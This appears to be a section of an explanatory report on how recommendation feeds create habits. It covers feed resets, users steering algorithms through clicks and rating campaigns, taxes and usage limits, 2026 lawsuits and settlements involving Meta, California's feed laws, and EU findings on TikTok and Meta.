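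Suppose Ana's score is 0.8 for chess and 0.2 for each of nine other topics. After a reset, the platform shows her one item on each topic. Each week after that, it sets chess's share of the menu to chess's share of her picks the week before.

| Week after the reset | Chess items on a menu of ten | Chess as a share of her picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 3 | 63% |
| 3 | 6 | 86% |
| 4 | 9 | 97% |

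Within a month, Ana is watching almost nothing but chess. If she had watched so much chess only because the platform kept showing it, her score for chess would be 0.2, like the others. She would then pick it 10 percent of the time, the platform would keep showing her one chess item per menu, and the reset would last.

A reset should therefore work better after a break that gives the habit time to fade. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, payments reduced use for three weeks, and about a third of that effect remained in the three weeks after the payments stopped. A break of similar length might help Ana's reset last, although the experiment measured total use, not the choice between topics.

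Resets also leave follows in place unless the platform deletes them, and on X, the accounts people had followed because of the algorithm still shaped their chronological feeds. In a more thorough reset, the platform would show Ana which accounts she had followed because of a recommendation and ask which ones she wanted to keep.

Past choices can also shape feeds that don't use profiling, which means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender without profiling. A chronological feed of followed accounts can meet this requirement, but it still depends on whom the person chose to follow. Many people also never change the default, and those who do may like the alternative less, as Facebook and Instagram users did in 2020.

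### Steering by refusing to click

If Ana knows that the platform learns from her clicks, she can use them to teach it what she wants. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead she has to look for this to be worthwhile. As in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, Ana has two selves. Her reflective self decides whether to open an item, and her impulsive self determines how long she spends on it. The platform maximises engagement. At the start of a session it doesn't know what kind of user she is, so it learns from what she opens.

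Suppose the platform can show a gossip clip or a lesson. Users who open the gossip stay for 20 minutes on average, and those who open the lesson stay for 10. The gossip is worth 4 to Ana and the lesson is worth 5, while most other users get more from the gossip. If Ana opens everything, the platform will keep showing her gossip even if it knows she would gain more from the lesson. To make the lesson more profitable while still opening it every time, she has to open gossip less than half the time, so that it averages under 10 minutes each time it is shown.

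Other users can make it harder for Ana to get lessons by refusing gossip. Suppose 30 percent of users, including Ana, refuse all gossip and the rest always open it. Starting a session with gossip still earns the platform an average of 14 minutes, compared with 10 for the lesson, so it starts with gossip. When Ana refuses, the platform can tell that she is one of the 30 percent, and it shows her lessons for the rest of the session. If 60 percent of users refused gossip, it would earn only 8 minutes on average, and a platform that looked only at the next item would start with the lesson.

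Refusing costs Ana 4 immediately and gains her 1 on each later item. With a discount factor of $\gamma$ per item, she comes out ahead if

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_{\text{lesson}}}{r_{\text{lesson}} - r_{\text{gossip}}}$$

where $r$ is what an item is worth to her. The left side is her effective horizon, which is roughly how many items ahead she considers. Here it has to exceed 5, so $\gamma$ must be above 0.8. Over a session of 30 items, one refusal followed by 29 lessons is worth 145 to her, while 30 gossip clips are worth 120. If her $\gamma$ is only 0.7, she opens the gossip every time and the platform never learns that she wanted something else. If the gossip were worth 4.8 to her, she would need a horizon of more than 25 items, although she would also lose less by giving in.

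Steering is easier when users can send a signal that takes a little effort. Suppose Ana can press a "not for me" button that takes 0.1 in effort. Only users like her have a reason to press it, so the platform can infer what kind of user she is even when she opens the gossip. She still has to open gossip slightly less than half the time, or the platform would still profit more from showing it to her. But her average loss from signaling falls from 4 to about 2.1, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 items to 3.1.

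This method uses path dependence to Ana's advantage, because one early refusal changes every later menu in the session. But in the model, the platform begins each session with the same beliefs about her, so she has to refuse again in each one. Shirali also assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the platform knows how each kind of user behaves. Judging by the phone experiment, many people would not look far enough ahead. People who have the most trouble resisting gossip may therefore also have the most trouble steering the platform away from it.

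### Steering other people's feeds

Under collaborative filtering, a person's clicks also affect the recommendations other people see. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, study campaigns that use this effect. For example, activists who believe a platform suppresses certain creators have urged people to like and share those creators' work.

Suppose 100 readers each rate the same four popular books 1, nine others each rate the same four niche books 1, and all other ratings are 0. The strength of each pattern (its singular value) is the square root of the number of 1s in it, so the popular pattern has a strength of 20 and the niche pattern has a strength of 6. If the platform has too little data to detect any pattern weaker than 6.5, it misses what the nine readers like and offers them popular books.

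Now 40 of the mainstream readers also give one of the niche books a 1. The strength of the niche pattern rises to about 6.7, so the platform detects it and recommends that book to the nine readers who want it. These 40 helpers still get popular books. Fedorova and colleagues prove that such a campaign can improve recommendations for the minority without making anyone else's worse, as long as the helpers don't rate the niche book so highly that the platform mistakes them for fans of it.

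They also tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a website where readers record and rate books. They trained a language model to recommend young-adult books, then changed the data to simulate 80 percent of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books joining a campaign for ten niche titles. Recommendations improved significantly for the readers who wanted those titles, and overall accuracy hardly changed. However, a real campaign is unlikely to recruit such a large share of mainstream readers.

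In a survey of 100 platform users, 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw. Campaigns to do this can reduce the advantage of items that became popular early, but they don't weaken anyone's own habits. They may also benefit the platform they are meant to protest, because the extra likes and views count as engagement. The owner of a network of fake accounts could use the same technique to promote anything.

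### Limits, prices and taxes

In Ichihashi and Kim's models, usage limits and flat subscription prices can remove the incentive to make a service addictive, though a subscription may not protect people who already have a habit. In practice, a limit changes nothing if it is too high to affect most people. A limit can also send users to other apps, as the limit-setting tool in the phone experiment did.

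A flat tax on advertising revenue would make attention less profitable, but it may not change what a platform shows. In the earlier example of the calm item and the hook, Ana spends 28 minutes on two hooks and 20 on two calm items. At 2 cents a minute, the hooks earn 56 cents and the calm items 40. A 50 percent tax cuts these to 28 and 20 cents, so a platform that counts both visits equally still has reason to show the hooks.

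A flat tax can work if the platform has other income that depends on what users gain. Suppose it also earns 5 cents in subscription fees for each unit of benefit to Ana. Two hooks give her a benefit of 4, and two calm items give her a benefit of 6. Without the tax, the platform earns 76 cents from the hooks and 70 cents from the calm items. With the tax, it earns 48 cents from the hooks and 50 cents from the calm items.

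A government could also tax away all ad revenue from time beyond 10 minutes a visit. Even without subscription income, the hooks would then earn 36 cents, less than the 40 cents the calm items would still earn. But this tax would also discourage platforms from showing a two-hour documentary that Ana would be glad to have watched.

### Lawsuits and the settlement with Meta

Liability for harm is a more targeted way to change the same calculation. The platform earns 16 cents more per user from the hooks than from the calm items, so it would prefer the calm items if it expected to pay more than that in damages for showing hooks.

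In March 2026, the jury in the Los Angeles case against Meta and YouTube found that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the judge refused in June to order a new trial, and both companies appealed in July. Meta takes in $6 million about every 12 minutes at its recent rate of revenue, so the verdict matters mainly for what it implies about similar cases.

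There are thousands of these lawsuits. On August 10, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected an attempt by Google, Meta, Snap and TikTok to stop them, according to CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules*. The companies had claimed immunity under Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. In Los Angeles, the woman's lawyers had tried to avoid this defence by focusing on design features such as autoplay, which starts the next video without a click. The Ninth Circuit's decision lets the cases continue but doesn't require any company to change its feed.

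In August 2026, New Mexico judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million, on top of the $375 million in penalties a jury imposed in March. He also limited users under 18 in the state to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and required Meta to hide the number of likes on minors' accounts by default. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, report that he did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendations, because doing so only for Meta would put it at a disadvantage to rivals that also use them. The time limit may weaken the habits of very heavy users, but it doesn't change how past viewing affects what users are shown next.

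Meta said it would appeal and that it was confident in its record of protecting teenagers. Masnick (2026), who is no admirer of Meta, argues in *New Mexico Judge Appoints Himself Meta’s New Product Manager* that judges lack the expertise to decide how apps should work. He also points out that Meta had suggested many of the changes.

Later that month, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the terms, most of which last for ten years. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, and a default block from midnight to 6 a.m. They need a parent's permission to turn off the two-hour limit. They can also turn off autoplay and make a feed without personalized recommendations their default.

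The option to switch feeds is the only one of these terms that directly reduces the influence of a teenager's viewing record on what she is shown, and it has an effect only if she or a parent chooses it. The time limit will probably affect only heavy users, because it is far above the 46 minutes a day that Meta had projected for the average Instagram user in 2026. Teenagers may spend longer than that average, however.

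The settlement also tries to deal with competition. Meta will pay about $18 billion over ten years, but 30 percent of that depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting a daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and paying matching amounts. Meta argues that teenagers who face restrictions on one app move to another. This is plausible given the phone experiment, though Meta also has a commercial reason to want its rivals under the same rules.

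### California's feed laws

California's law SB 976 goes further by barring platforms from showing minors feeds built from their past behaviour unless a parent consents. It also caps a minor's default feed at one hour a day.

Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block California's addictive-feeds law, arguing that choosing what to show is a form of speech. Judge Edward Davila refused on August 5, 2026. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that he distinguished moderation from personalization, calling a personalized feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". Under this distinction, a platform expresses a view when it removes posts about self-harm as unacceptable, but not when it shows someone cat videos because software predicts she will watch them.

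Meta then argued that the restrictions would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable", according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026). Davila again refused to block the law, as Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports.

Davila's comparison with a mirror helps California on the question of speech, but it leaves out one of the better reasons for the law. If recommendations can create habits, as the models in this field suggest, a feed influences the interests it appears to reflect, which a mirror doesn't do. The companies could also use this point to argue that a feed is more like speech because it shapes what people think about.

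A newer law, AB 1709, bans personalized feeds and autoplay for users under 16 from January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $50,000 per affected child. Meta, Google and TikTok sued in November 2026. Rijo's *Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban* (2026) reports that Meta compares its feed to a newspaper choosing which stories to print, and also relies on Section 230. EPIC, a privacy group, replies in *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* that the companies are mostly repeating arguments Davila had already rejected. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group from outside the industry, also objects to the law. It warned that platforms will have to collect more data to find out who is under 16, as Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes.

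Of the American measures, these two laws act most directly on path dependence, because they stop a platform from using a child's record to choose what to show her next. They don't remove follows or existing habits, and they may delay some effects rather than prevent them. A Californian who gets her first personalized feed at 16 would be in a similar position to the people on X whose views changed when they turned the algorithm on. The delay could still matter if habits form more easily in childhood. It would also make attracting children early less profitable for a far-sighted platform.

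### European rules on addictive design

The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, has issued three relevant preliminary findings in 2026. The companies can contest these findings before the Commission decides whether they broke the law.

In February, the Commission found that TikTok's infinite scroll and other features could put people into "autopilot mode". The company could be fined up to 6 percent of its parent's worldwide turnover. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July, the Commission made similar findings about autoplay and infinite scroll on Facebook and Instagram. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, puts the possible fine at up to $12 billion.

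Autoplay and infinite scroll remove the pauses in which a user might decide to stop. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, they give her reflective self fewer chances to end a session. Restricting these features could shorten her sessions and so weaken her habit of using the app. But the platform would still use her viewing record to choose the next video, so the restrictions would do little to change which topics she watches.

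The third finding is the closest to path dependence. In November, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* announced a case against the recommender itself, over what it called the "rabbit hole effect". Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) describes this as an instruction to change the feed. An effective change would have to weaken the influence of a few recent views on the next recommendations, for example by mixing in other topics or requiring more evidence before the system concentrates on one.

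The Commission could test such a change with bots that watch the same harmful videos before and after it. That would show whether TikTok's model had become slower to narrow a user's feed. To find out whether people also watched less of the harmful material, TikTok would have to introduce the change for a random group of real users and compare them with everyone else.
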